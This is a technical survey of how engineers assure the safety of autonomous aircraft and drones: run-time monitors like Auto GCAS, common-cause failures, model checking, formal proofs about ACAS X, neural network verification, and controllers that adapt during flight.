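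In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 dived from above 17,000 ft (5,200 m) to below 8,000 ft (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 ft (900 m) above the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 followed in late 2019. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, credit Auto GCAS with saving nine lives by about 2020.

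This is good evidence that a simple monitor with a single recovery manoeuvre can prevent real accidents. The count of saves does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out emergencies in which the system acted too late or not at all. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% but do not say what that figure measures.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots could switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. The team therefore had to learn how late the system could intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers classed an intervention as a nuisance if the aircraft still had more than 1.5 seconds to spare.

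At 20 m/s, the example drone's monitor must intervene by the time the drone is 56 m from a wall. A similar rule would stop it from intervening when the drone is more than about 86 m away. Without such a rule, the drone's operator might switch off the monitor for intervening too early.

### Fourteen test points on the VISTA

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for research. In five flights in September 2024 they completed 14 test points, in which a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

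The filter kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 ft (5,700 m) and a ceiling of 22,700 ft (6,900 m) and never let it cross the virtual fence. In one test, the pilot flew along the fence and tried for about 25 seconds to roll into the forbidden area. The filter cancelled most of the roll command. The pilot quickly regained full control when turning away from a limit.

The load factor went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. The team enforced these limits by capping the command, so the blending method was not responsible. The cap would have worked if the aircraft had responded as its simplified model predicted, but the real response overshot. The team could have added a margin or used a better model.

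Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot kept pushing and the backup's share of the blended command rose and fell. A stronger filter would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot with less control. The filter also began to act fairly far above the altitude floor.

In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter was not designed to prevent. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A planner blocked at every limit the monitor enforces may likewise move towards a danger the monitor does not check for.

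Fourteen successes show that the method works on a fast, full-size aircraft, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail. In addition, the filter supervised only a human pilot. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, and the method does not depend on who gives the commands. However, a planner could produce sequences of commands that no test pilot would think of. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

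### When monitors disagree

Hook and Skoog describe a safety system built by NASA researchers that gives a drone separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries, along with a forced-landing system. They argue that several simple monitors are easier to verify than one that does everything. Each monitor can request a type of manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequences of a violation would be. A component they call the "moral compass" then selects the request from the monitor reporting the most serious consequences, following rules that put human life above the aircraft and safety above the mission. A separate switch handles cases in which some of the system's data is no longer reliable.

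This arrangement deals with the most serious danger first, as a human pilot would, but it can break one limit while enforcing another. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, so it climbs first and crosses the fence on the way. An integrated system could have looked for a manoeuvre that satisfied both limits. Engineers have built one for fighters, which rejects any turn that would avoid another aircraft but lead into the ground. However, such systems cost more and take longer to develop.

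Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, tested a simpler set of priorities on an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center:

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation failure or low battery | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost control link | Fly to an assigned site and land | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 ft (15 m) | Hover | 3 |

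The system also estimated how likely the drone was to lose control and how badly a crash would hurt people below. Based on both estimates, it did nothing, sent the drone to an assigned site or landed it immediately.

The software chose from so few actions that engineers could list its failure cases before flight. Neogi, Young and Dill report in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that the team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures. The team removed duplicates, ran all 92 remaining cases, corrected the errors they found and ran the cases again. Engineers could not draw up such a list for the planner of Dong and colleagues.

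In the first 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done, and in the next 54 it sent its commands to the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team set a constant high wind in the software to raise the estimated risk of losing control. In one flight, the drone came within 15 m of a building while approaching a crowd. The system correctly chose to fly to the assigned landing site rather than hover, but the building remained a hazard, and the table had no response designed for both hazards together.

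In another flight, two safety systems acted on the same drone. As the drone approached a building, a brief loss of the telemetry signal triggered the autopilot's failsafe, which turned it towards a landing site before the monitor had reacted to the building. Later, the monitor called for an immediate landing because the battery was low. The pilot took over and flew the drone back towards the launch point before landing it.

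Ancel and colleagues say that the tests verified the software but did not fully validate it. The autopilot carried out every recovery, whereas a complete system would have had an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot failed. The tests also did not evaluate how the autopilot flew after accepting a command.

### A language model at the controls

If the guarantee does not depend on the untrusted function, a monitor should be able to contain even a very unpredictable function. *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, controlled a small drone during a search. The monitor kept the drone out of the restricted areas throughout.

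In the other scenarios the monitor enforced temporary no-fly zones, steered the drone east to avoid another aircraft, and made many small corrections to keep it inside a narrow corridor. Harris is a founder of SAIF Autonomy, which built the monitor. He does not say how many flights took place or how many times the monitor intervened, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

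It was also meant to identify what such a system needs. The language model must be able to cope when the monitor refuses a command, since otherwise it might repeat the command indefinitely. It must also issue commands in a formal language, which makes them easier to check before the drone acts. Harris also wants limits on how the model interprets instructions. A monitor that checks positions and boundaries will not detect that the model has misinterpreted its task and is searching the wrong field.

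### Failures that the monitor shares with the planner

Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe action once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails once in every 10,000 demands. If these failures are independent, an unsafe action gets through at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

or once in ten million hours. But suppose the planner and the monitor use the same position sensor, and in 1% of demands an error in that sensor also hides the danger from the monitor. The rate is then

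10⁻³ × (10⁻² + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

or once in about 100,000 hours, which is a hundred times worse. Making the monitor itself ten times more reliable would barely change this result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor. Reducing the shared errors from 1% to 0.1% would cut the risk by a factor of nine.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can come from more than a shared sensor. The planner and monitor may also share a computer, a power supply, a map or a mistaken assumption. If both overestimate how hard a loaded drone can brake, the monitor will approve the planner's bad plans. Neogi and colleagues therefore list independence from the monitored system among the conditions that make run-time assurance useful. The monitor must also check a clearly specified property and have a higher level of assurance than the system it monitors.

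Independent sensors add weight and cost, which matters on a small drone. The input manager can catch some shared errors by comparing different kinds of measurement. Auto GCAS also takes no action if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The monitor's software can also contain errors. NASA engineers write some monitors in Copilot, a language for describing the conditions to watch for, and Copilot automatically translates these descriptions into C code for the aircraft. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as the original description specifies. While developing the tool, the team found several errors in Copilot, including memory faults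 and a function that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The proof covers only the translation, so it would not detect that an engineer had entered the wrong speed limit in the description.

### Repeated switching and unsafe recoveries

A monitor can also cause trouble when all its parts work. Suppose it brakes the example drone at the threshold and returns control to the planner as soon as the margin is positive again. The planner is still commanding forward flight, so the drone accelerates and the monitor brakes again. This cycle, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter, can repeat several times a second, which wears out components and may destabilise the drone.

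The usual solution is a latch, which keeps the recovery function in control until the drone meets a separate condition, such as a margin of 10 m and a new plan that passes the check. A strict condition prevents chatter but may leave the drone hovering and using energy. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the untrusted function was not working properly.

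Recovery manoeuvres can themselves be dangerous. In one of the NASA flights, the system ordered an immediate landing because the drone was flying over a dense virtual crowd in a high wind. The drone began to descend in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. Landing may have been less risky than flying on and possibly losing control, but the ground below could still have been unsafe. Checking the manoeuvre in advance, as gatekeeper does, avoids this problem. Hobbs and colleagues add that with such a check, even the program that searches for backup paths does not need to be trustworthy.

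False alarms matter for the same reason. If a monitor triggers an unnecessary landing once every 100 hours, and one such landing in 1,000 injures somebody, the monitor causes injuries at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. This equals the rate of unsafe actions that the monitor fails to stop in the shared-sensor example.

Engineers can look for such problems before they build anything. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A correcting filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. The test aircraft would also carry a safety pilot and have its own safety limits, which would switch off the experimental software if breached.

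The analysis maps every command and every piece of feedback that passes between the people, aircraft and software involved. For each command, the engineers consider how it could be unsafe for the controller to give it in the wrong circumstances, fail to give it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. They then work out how each case could arise and write requirements to prevent it. The researchers also list scenarios in which one cause could lead to several unsafe commands.

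An analysis that looks only for broken components would miss many of these cases, because every component would be working as specified. On a delivery drone, for example, the monitor might return control to a planner that still holds the plan the monitor has just rejected, or it might start a landing at one site when the remote pilot has just cleared people from another.

### How much assurance a monitor adds

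Neogi and colleagues propose comparing monitors and their responses by "assurance efficacy", the amount by which they reduce operational risk for a given hazard compared with the same system without them. In the earlier calculation, the monitor reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The same monitor might do nothing about a failing battery, so its efficacy depends on the hazard.

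Adding up the reductions for different hazards can mislead. Suppose one response reduces a hazard from catastrophic, which involves deaths, to major, which does not, but hardly affects a second hazard that was already only major. Another response reduces both hazards moderately and achieves a larger total reduction. A designer who compared the totals would choose the second response, although only the first prevents the deaths.

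For this reason they propose only a partial ordering, in which some responses cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a parachute makes a crash less severe, while an early warning of motor failure makes one less likely. Even if both reduced the risk by the same amount, giving them the same score would hide that difference.

They are also wary of numerical estimates, which are hard to validate for new kinds of aircraft because of rare events and unforeseen interactions. Measuring the figures in the reliability calculation would be very hard. They suggest that simplicity may be a useful indicator, since one independent response to one hazard may give more assurance than several responses with complicated logic to choose between them. They leave defining and validating such measures to later work.

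Run-time assurance adds cost, components that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

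## Proving properties of a planner before flight

Verifying a controller exhaustively means showing that a property holds in every situation the controller can meet. Katz and colleagues point out that simulations cannot guarantee this because they never cover every scenario. Formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of software and the machines it controls, can provide that guarantee under stated assumptions. How much they can prove depends heavily on how the software chooses its actions.

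### Model checking on a small drone

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach and tests whether a property holds. Consider an invented drone with four modes: deliver, hold, return and landed. Its radio link is up or down and can change at any step. Its battery is OK or low, and once low it stays low. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Four rules, in order of priority, define the transitions between modes:

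1. If the drone is delivering and the battery is low, it returns.
2. If the drone is delivering and the link is down, it holds.
3. If the drone is holding and the link is up, it resumes the delivery.
4. If the drone is returning, it lands at the next step.

Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The requirement that a low battery always leads to a landing becomes

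□(battery low ⇒ ◇ landed)

The checker starts with the drone delivering, the link up and the battery OK, and follows every possible transition. It finds a counterexample in which the link drops, the drone holds, the battery runs low during the hold, and the link never comes back. No rule applies any more, so the drone holds until its battery is empty. A tester who tried each rule separately would have found nothing wrong. If the engineers add a rule that sends a holding drone home when its battery is low, the checker confirms the property for every reachable state.

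This model doesn't include energy or distance, so it can't show whether the drone has enough charge to get home. Replacing "OK or low" with 400 charge levels, one watt-hour apart, and adding a position on a 100 × 100 grid would raise the number of states from 16 to 32 million. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

### Checking an agent against the Rules of the Air

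In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an agent, a program that makes the decisions a pilot would otherwise make. Pilots in the UK must follow the Rules of the Air, so evidence that an agent follows them too could help persuade a regulator.

The researchers began with three rules. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and never taxi without permission. They wrote the first rule as the formula □(object approaching ⇒ direction = right).

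The first two rules can conflict, so the researchers used them to test the method. They changed the agent so that it no longer put avoiding collisions ahead of correcting its course. The agent then began to turn right to avoid an aircraft but turned left again to get back on course, and the checker found the fault. Checking a rule took milliseconds for a simple version of the agent, and minutes to hours for a 44-plan version written in a language for agents that reason about beliefs and goals.

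Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Seven came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

One property failed because the agent requested its fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the old reading after only two of them. It could therefore hold two different readings at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. The checker found the error in under six minutes. After the researchers corrected it, the checker took almost two hours to confirm that the property held on every path through the program. Simulated flights had missed the error because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel.

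Many rules are hard to express in this form. The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and some of the rules are ambiguous or depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. The first study also left out rules with specific heights and distances, because the agent received only messages such as "object approaching" and its model contained no distances.

A formula can also leave out much of what a rule requires. The larger study used the same formula for three rules: turn right, take all possible measures against a collision, and never fly dangerously close. The formula requires only that if the agent registers an intruder, it eventually switches to its emergency-avoidance phase. A separate route planner then has to find a way round the intruder. The researchers assumed that it always would, so their proof does not verify the component that an adaptive planner would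 replace.

To check a minimum separation of 500 ft (152 m), Webster and colleagues built a more detailed model with positions and speeds. In a head-on encounter, the aircraft kept that separation at every sensor range checked, from 16,700 to 20,000 ft (5.1 to 6.1 km) in one-metre steps. But at the longest range, the model predicted a separation of 1,129 ft, while a flight simulator gave 820 ft. In the model, the aircraft could change heading instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model predicted 929 ft, still 109 ft more than the simulator. The detailed model also covered only a single head-on approach, whereas the abstract model covered any intruder the sensor might report.

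### Proofs about the ACAS X table

Position and speed vary continuously, so a checker that lists states can only approximate them. Hybrid-systems proofs avoid that approximation by combining discrete decisions with differential equations for the motion between them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used such proofs to examine the ACAS X table for airliners while the system was still in development (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

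Researchers worked out where each ACAS X advisory is safe. Nobody can prove that the system prevents every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close when the encounter begins. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 200 m/s. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 ft per minute and immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft gains 30 m, the height of the near-collision volume, in about 5.6 seconds. The intruder must still be at least 150 m away at that point, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts about 1.3 km away or farther.

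The general theorem has the form

P → [α] Q

This means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of the program α. P includes the condition that the first advisory is safe at the aircraft's starting positions. The program chooses an advisory that meets the same condition, lets the aircraft fly, and repeats this any number of times. Q is the condition that there is no near collision. The team proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a computer proof system.

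The ACAS X proof used a description of the safe region that refers to every future moment, which makes it easy to reason about but slow to evaluate. The team therefore derived a formula that needs only arithmetic and proved it equivalent to the original description. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work. The paper's method generates the arithmetic formula automatically from the aircraft's trajectory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas to show how to change a verified model while keeping its proof.

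The arithmetic formula let a computer check about 649 billion points in the table against the proven regions. Assuming pilots took three seconds to respond, 97.7% of the points were either safe or so dangerous that no advisory could make them safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was not provably safe, but another advisory would have been.

The team also ran the comparison for pilots who respond immediately. In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards an intruder 1,200 ft above it, which was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would have passed through each other's altitude well before they met horizontally, leaving them about 1,000 ft (300 m) apart vertically when they met. The table's advisory was not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off and the intruder came within 67 ft (20 m) of its height. The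 designers traced much of the problem to how the table estimated horizontal timing and began to improve it.

Many of the 15 billion points may be harmless in practice, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct itself. A journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extends the proofs to later advisories. The comparison also leaves out the penalties that ACAS X adds in flight, such as those for flying near the ground, and covers only the table's grid points. The system interpolates between these points, and an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner.

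The proofs also assumed that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped that assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder can change its vertical speed or its course. They identified conditions under which the other aircraft can always avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

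### Verifying a neural network on its own

An early table for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, took up more than 2 GB. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB, and these networks became one of the first test cases for neural network verification.

Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, x), so each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which case applies to each unit reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that delays choosing between the two cases for as long as possible. It also calculates bounds on each unit's input, which often rule one case out. After the solver had split about a tenth of the units into cases, the bounds often determined which case applied to all the others.

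The researchers tested ten properties, some on one network and others on dozens:

- When an intruder was directly ahead, none of the 42 networks tested ever advised "clear of conflict".
- One network gave advice that contradicted the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it.
- Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the property.
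- The solver ran out of time on one property altogether, and on four of the 45 networks for another.

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. The solver also used rounded arithmetic, so its answers are not strictly guaranteed to be correct. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used to analyse images.

### Verifying the whole flight loop

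A property of the network alone relates one input to its output. Proving that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not show that the turn comes early enough, or that the next advisory won't undo it. To prove either, engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together, second by second.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before giving it to the networks. Whenever they found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the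 original system without rounding.

Within a minute the method found near collisions that also occurred in the original system. In one, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

Proving the rounded system safe for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (305 to 366 m/s) took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. No delivery drone flies nearly that fast. The original system allowed a collision at 964 ft/s (294 m/s), just below the range covered by the proof.

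Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When they were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none.

These results apply to networks made from an early prototype, and other networks have done better. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports safety proofs for the whole loop with networks inspired by ACAS X. The proofs hold as long as the aircraft's motion stays within assumed bounds, and looser bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

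*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to guarantee the safety of a whole control loop by checking only the neural network. The method starts from a hybrid-systems proof that a range of actions is safe in each state. It derives from this proof a formula that every network output must satisfy, then proves that every output does. The guarantee has no time limit. For networks that give vertical advisories, the method proved some scenarios safe and, in others, listed every region with counterexamples.

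### Checking each plan instead of the planner

Engineers can spend days analysing a table or a trained network before flight, but the medical-delivery planner builds its search tree only during the flight. As in run-time assurance, they can treat such a planner as an untrusted function and prove only that a plan checker is correct. The checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each plan before the drone flies it.

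The checker needs four inputs: the proposed plan, the drone's current state with its possible errors, the limits (such as no-fly zones and the energy reserve), and the last plan it accepted.

A test of a planner's decisions can come directly from a proof. Teuber and colleagues describe the tool ModelPlex, which turns a proven model into a formula that compares the state before and after a decision. For a car following another, the formula always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only when they meet conditions that keep the car safe.

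The same reasoning works for the example drone approaching a wall. Suppose the checker runs every T seconds. If the drone accelerates at u until the next check, it must still be able to stop afterwards. Leaving out the reaction time, this requires a distance of

d ≥ vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2a)

At 20 m/s with T = 1 second, the drone needs 69.4 m to stop if it first accelerates at 2 m/s², 60 m if it first holds its speed and 40 m if it brakes fully straight away. With 65 m available, the checker would reject the acceleration but let the drone hold its speed.

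Further tests must check that a delivery plan stays outside every no-fly zone, maintains the drone's reserve even in the worst forecast wind, and ends at a usable landing site. Each test is a calculation on a single plan, whereas the planner may have simulated thousands of flights to find it.

If no new plan passes, the drone can keep following the last accepted plan, which ends in a backup manoeuvre, as it does under gatekeeper. If the checker has not yet accepted any plan, the drone should not take off. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues instead suggested replacing an unsafe advisory with a safe one. They also considered adding the proven regions to the costs that ACAS X calculates in flight, so that it would avoid choosing unsafe advisories.

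*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes a verified controller that selects from a dictionary of action sequences. The controller can adapt to new priorities and goals during operation, and its safety guarantee has no time limit under the model's assumptions. This is close to what an adaptive planner needs, although a dictionary offers fewer choices than a free search.

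### Four kinds of controller compared

| Controller | What engineers can prove | Cost in these examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule set | A property holds in every reachable combination of modes and events | Milliseconds to hours per property |
| Frozen table | Each entry is safe under the model, or appears on a list of exceptions | Hundreds of hours of human work, then 649 billion arithmetic checks |
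| Neural network alone | Every input in a given range produces an acceptable output | About ten days for ten properties, with some checks unfinished |
| Neural network in the flight loop | No path leads to a collision, for limited speeds and rounded inputs | 32 minutes for 3.7 million cases |
| Search algorithm with a plan checker | Every plan the drone flies has passed a proven test | One proof of the checker, then a short calculation for each plan |

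The figures come from different computers and problems, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Proofs about a rule set or a table cover its decisions, but with a search algorithm, engineers can realistically prove only general properties, such as that it stops on time or never returns a path it has not tested. They would have to cover every forecast, map and battery level to prove which path it will choose. Guarantees that a search finds a good path often assume unlimited computing time, but the medical-delivery planner has to stop when the drone reaches its next waypoint.

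### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof applies only to the model and the specification. The 500 ft rule, for example, held in a model that overestimated the separation by 109 ft.

Engineers can reduce the problem by making weaker assumptions, as Cleaveland and colleagues did when they let the intruder manoeuvre, but they can then prove fewer situations safe. They can also test the model, as Webster and colleagues did with a flight simulator, or have the drone check in flight whether its measured motion matches the model's predictions.

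The objection to idealised models has less force against counterexamples, so these models are more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. Bak and Tran replayed their counterexamples on the original networks, under conditions easier than any real flight. If a system causes a collision even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, better sensors will not fix the fault.

Errors in the specification are harder to deal with, because a proof cannot reveal a missing requirement. Even a requirement taken from the law may be too simple. Webster and colleagues improved their agent so that it would turn left if an oncoming aircraft appeared to be turning to its own left, since turning right would then make a collision more likely. The improved agent violated the original formula, so they had to write a separate formula for each possible intention of the other pilot.

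In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that proving a property of an AI model provides practical assurance only if engineers connect that property to the requirements of the whole system. They consider large AI models very hard to verify directly because they are so big and open-ended. In their research agenda, they instead propose using these models as assistants, for example to draft specifications, and checking the output independently wherever engineers can define what correct means.

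AI could take over much of the proof work that took the ACAS X team hundreds of hours, because a proof system checks every step in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Specifications need more human attention. If an AI system drafts an energy requirement that leaves out the wind, the proof system can accept a correct proof that the planner meets it, and the drone may still run out of charge on the way home.

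## Planners that change themselves during flight

Tests and proofs apply to the version of the software that engineers examined. If the planner changes its model, parameters or goals during a flight, some of that evidence may no longer apply to the software controlling the drone.

Suppose the example drone's planner estimates its braking from its own recent stops. After several stops into a strong headwind, which helps slow the drone, the estimate rises from 5 to 8 m/s². The planner then allows 35 m instead of 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The next time the drone brakes for a wall in still air, it hits the wall at about 12 m/s. The code contains no error, but every earlier test of the stopping distance used a different braking estimate.

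### Why correct code is not enough

In a 2007 University of York report, *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues call a system adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from its initial design, its current and recent inputs and the condition of its hardware. This is narrower than the usual meaning. It includes a neural network that learns in flight to compensate for a damaged wing, but excludes the medical-delivery planner, even though that planner replans constantly, because anyone with the same code, forecast and random numbers could reproduce its route.

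The program that runs such a network is fixed and works like an interpreter for the rules the network has learned. A developer could write it to the strictest level of DO-178B, then the main standard for airborne software, and prove that its arithmetic is correct. But the aircraft's behaviour depends on the learned rules, which that evidence does not cover. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a conventional safety argument could be misleading, because it would verify the implementation without validating the behaviour.

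Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a NASA and Honeywell study for the FAA, why testing against requirements also works poorly. In such a test, an engineer sets the inputs, works out the correct output from the requirement and compares it with what the software does. A learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range, so no set of tests covers them all. The engineer also may not know the correct output, because it depends on everything the system has learned so far, which nobody can observe directly. For example, whether the planner should accept a path that requires the drone to stop within 45 m depends on the planner's current braking estimate.

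Wilkinson and colleagues call the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis". Testers of ordinary software often divide the inputs into classes and try one example from each. Wilkinson's team wanted an equivalent for learned settings, and a way to measure how many of those settings the tests had covered, but knew of no technique for either.

### Ways to limit the change

The most direct limit restricts which parameters may change and how far. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping each learned parameter within a range that engineers have verified, with a monitor that detects any value outside it. If the example drone's braking estimate may move only between 2.5 and 5 m/s², the headwind can no longer push it above the tested value and cause a crash. The stopping distance from 20 m/s then lies between 50 and 90 m and changes steadily across that range, so engineers can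 check the two ends. Few parameters are this simple, and parameters that change together may interact.

When an estimate leaves its range, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest returning parameters that affect only efficiency to a fixed value, such as the middle of the range, but warn that the jump itself could be unsafe. For braking, the cautious end of the range would be a better fallback than the middle. If damage reduced the drone's true braking deceleration to 2.4 m/s², a planner that fell back to the middle would suddenly assume 3.75 m/s² and allow about 30 m too little to stop.

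Limits can also remove the benefit of adapting. Alexander and colleagues point out that a damaged aircraft may need unusual control movements to stay in the air, and a limit on each control surface could prevent those movements. They prefer limits on the motion of the whole aircraft.

Another option is to update the software only on the ground, so that the tested version is the one that flies. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural-network fuel gauge. Its developers trained it on simulated sensor readings and then froze it. They also showed mathematically that its output stayed well behaved between the test points. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend checking a frozen system on data not used in training and showing that learning cannot restart by accident. However, a frozen system can handle only the situations its developers thought of and those in between.

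Engineers can also run an update in parallel with the current version before giving it control, feeding both the same sensor data and comparing their outputs. Alexander and colleagues propose such "back-to-back" checks against a conventional controller, in conditions that controller can handle. Similarly, the risk monitor on NASA's eight-rotor drone only recorded its decisions for 61 flights before it could act on them.

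A difference between the two versions does not prove that either is wrong. Jacklin (2008) notes in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that two adaptive controllers may reach the same end by different paths. For planners, checking whether each route meets the safety requirements makes more sense than checking whether the routes match. When the versions run in parallel, the new one also gets no feedback from its own commands, so an update that would make the drone oscillate may look harmless until it takes control.

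The most demanding approach is to repeat the verification in flight and adopt a change only if it passes. Researchers have built systems that do this when the mission or operating conditions change.

### Synthesising a new mission controller

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) starts with a drone patrolling at high altitude and sending back low-resolution video. The operators learn that someone in a red jacket has gone missing nearby. They want the drone to search at low altitude, using high-resolution photographs and a new image-processing module, without flying home first.

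Their system needs a model of the drone and its surroundings, the old controller, the new mission and a set of transition requirements. In this case, the drone must not install the module while the camera is in use, and must point the camera downwards before the search begins. The operators write the missions and requirements in temporal logic. While the drone is flying, a program synthesises a controller that satisfies them, and the operators upload it.

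Four events mark the change. At hotSwap the new controller replaces the old one, at stopOld the old mission's rules cease to apply, at reconfig the drone changes its software components, and at startNew the new mission's rules begin. The synthesised controller must guarantee that:

1. The old mission's safety rules hold until stopOld.
2. The transition requirements hold.
3. □(startNew ⇒ new mission), so the new mission's rules hold from startNew onwards.
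4. □(hotSwap ⇒ ◇stopOld ∧ ◇reconfig ∧ ◇startNew), so the drone cannot remain stuck between missions.

The first condition covers only safety rules, which define what must never happen. The old mission's goals end at the swap unless the operators say otherwise, because a drone that had to complete every pending delivery could never abandon one for something urgent.

A standard transition requirement is that the drone must always follow either the old rules or the new ones. This works only if the drone can satisfy both sets at the moment of changeover. If the patrol rules required the drone to stay above 100 m and the search rules required it to stay below 30 m, no controller could meet the requirement. The operators would have to allow a period when neither set applies and write separate rules for the descent.

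The drone keeps moving while people write the new mission, so nobody knows exactly where it will be when the new mission replaces the old one. In another example, a drone carries three types of package between places A, B and C and must never fly empty because it needs a minimum weight. The operators then add a fourth place, D, and change the deliveries. The synthesised controller has to work from every point the old plan can reach, whether the drone is between C and A with one package or between B and C with two. When Zudaire and colleagues added further weight requirements, the controller delayed the changeover in one of these cases.

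To find a controller, the program searches for choices that meet all the conditions whatever uncontrolled events occur. If it finds that none exists, the drone can continue its old mission. For missions that repeat a set of tasks indefinitely, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the model is subject to the same state explosion that limits model checking.

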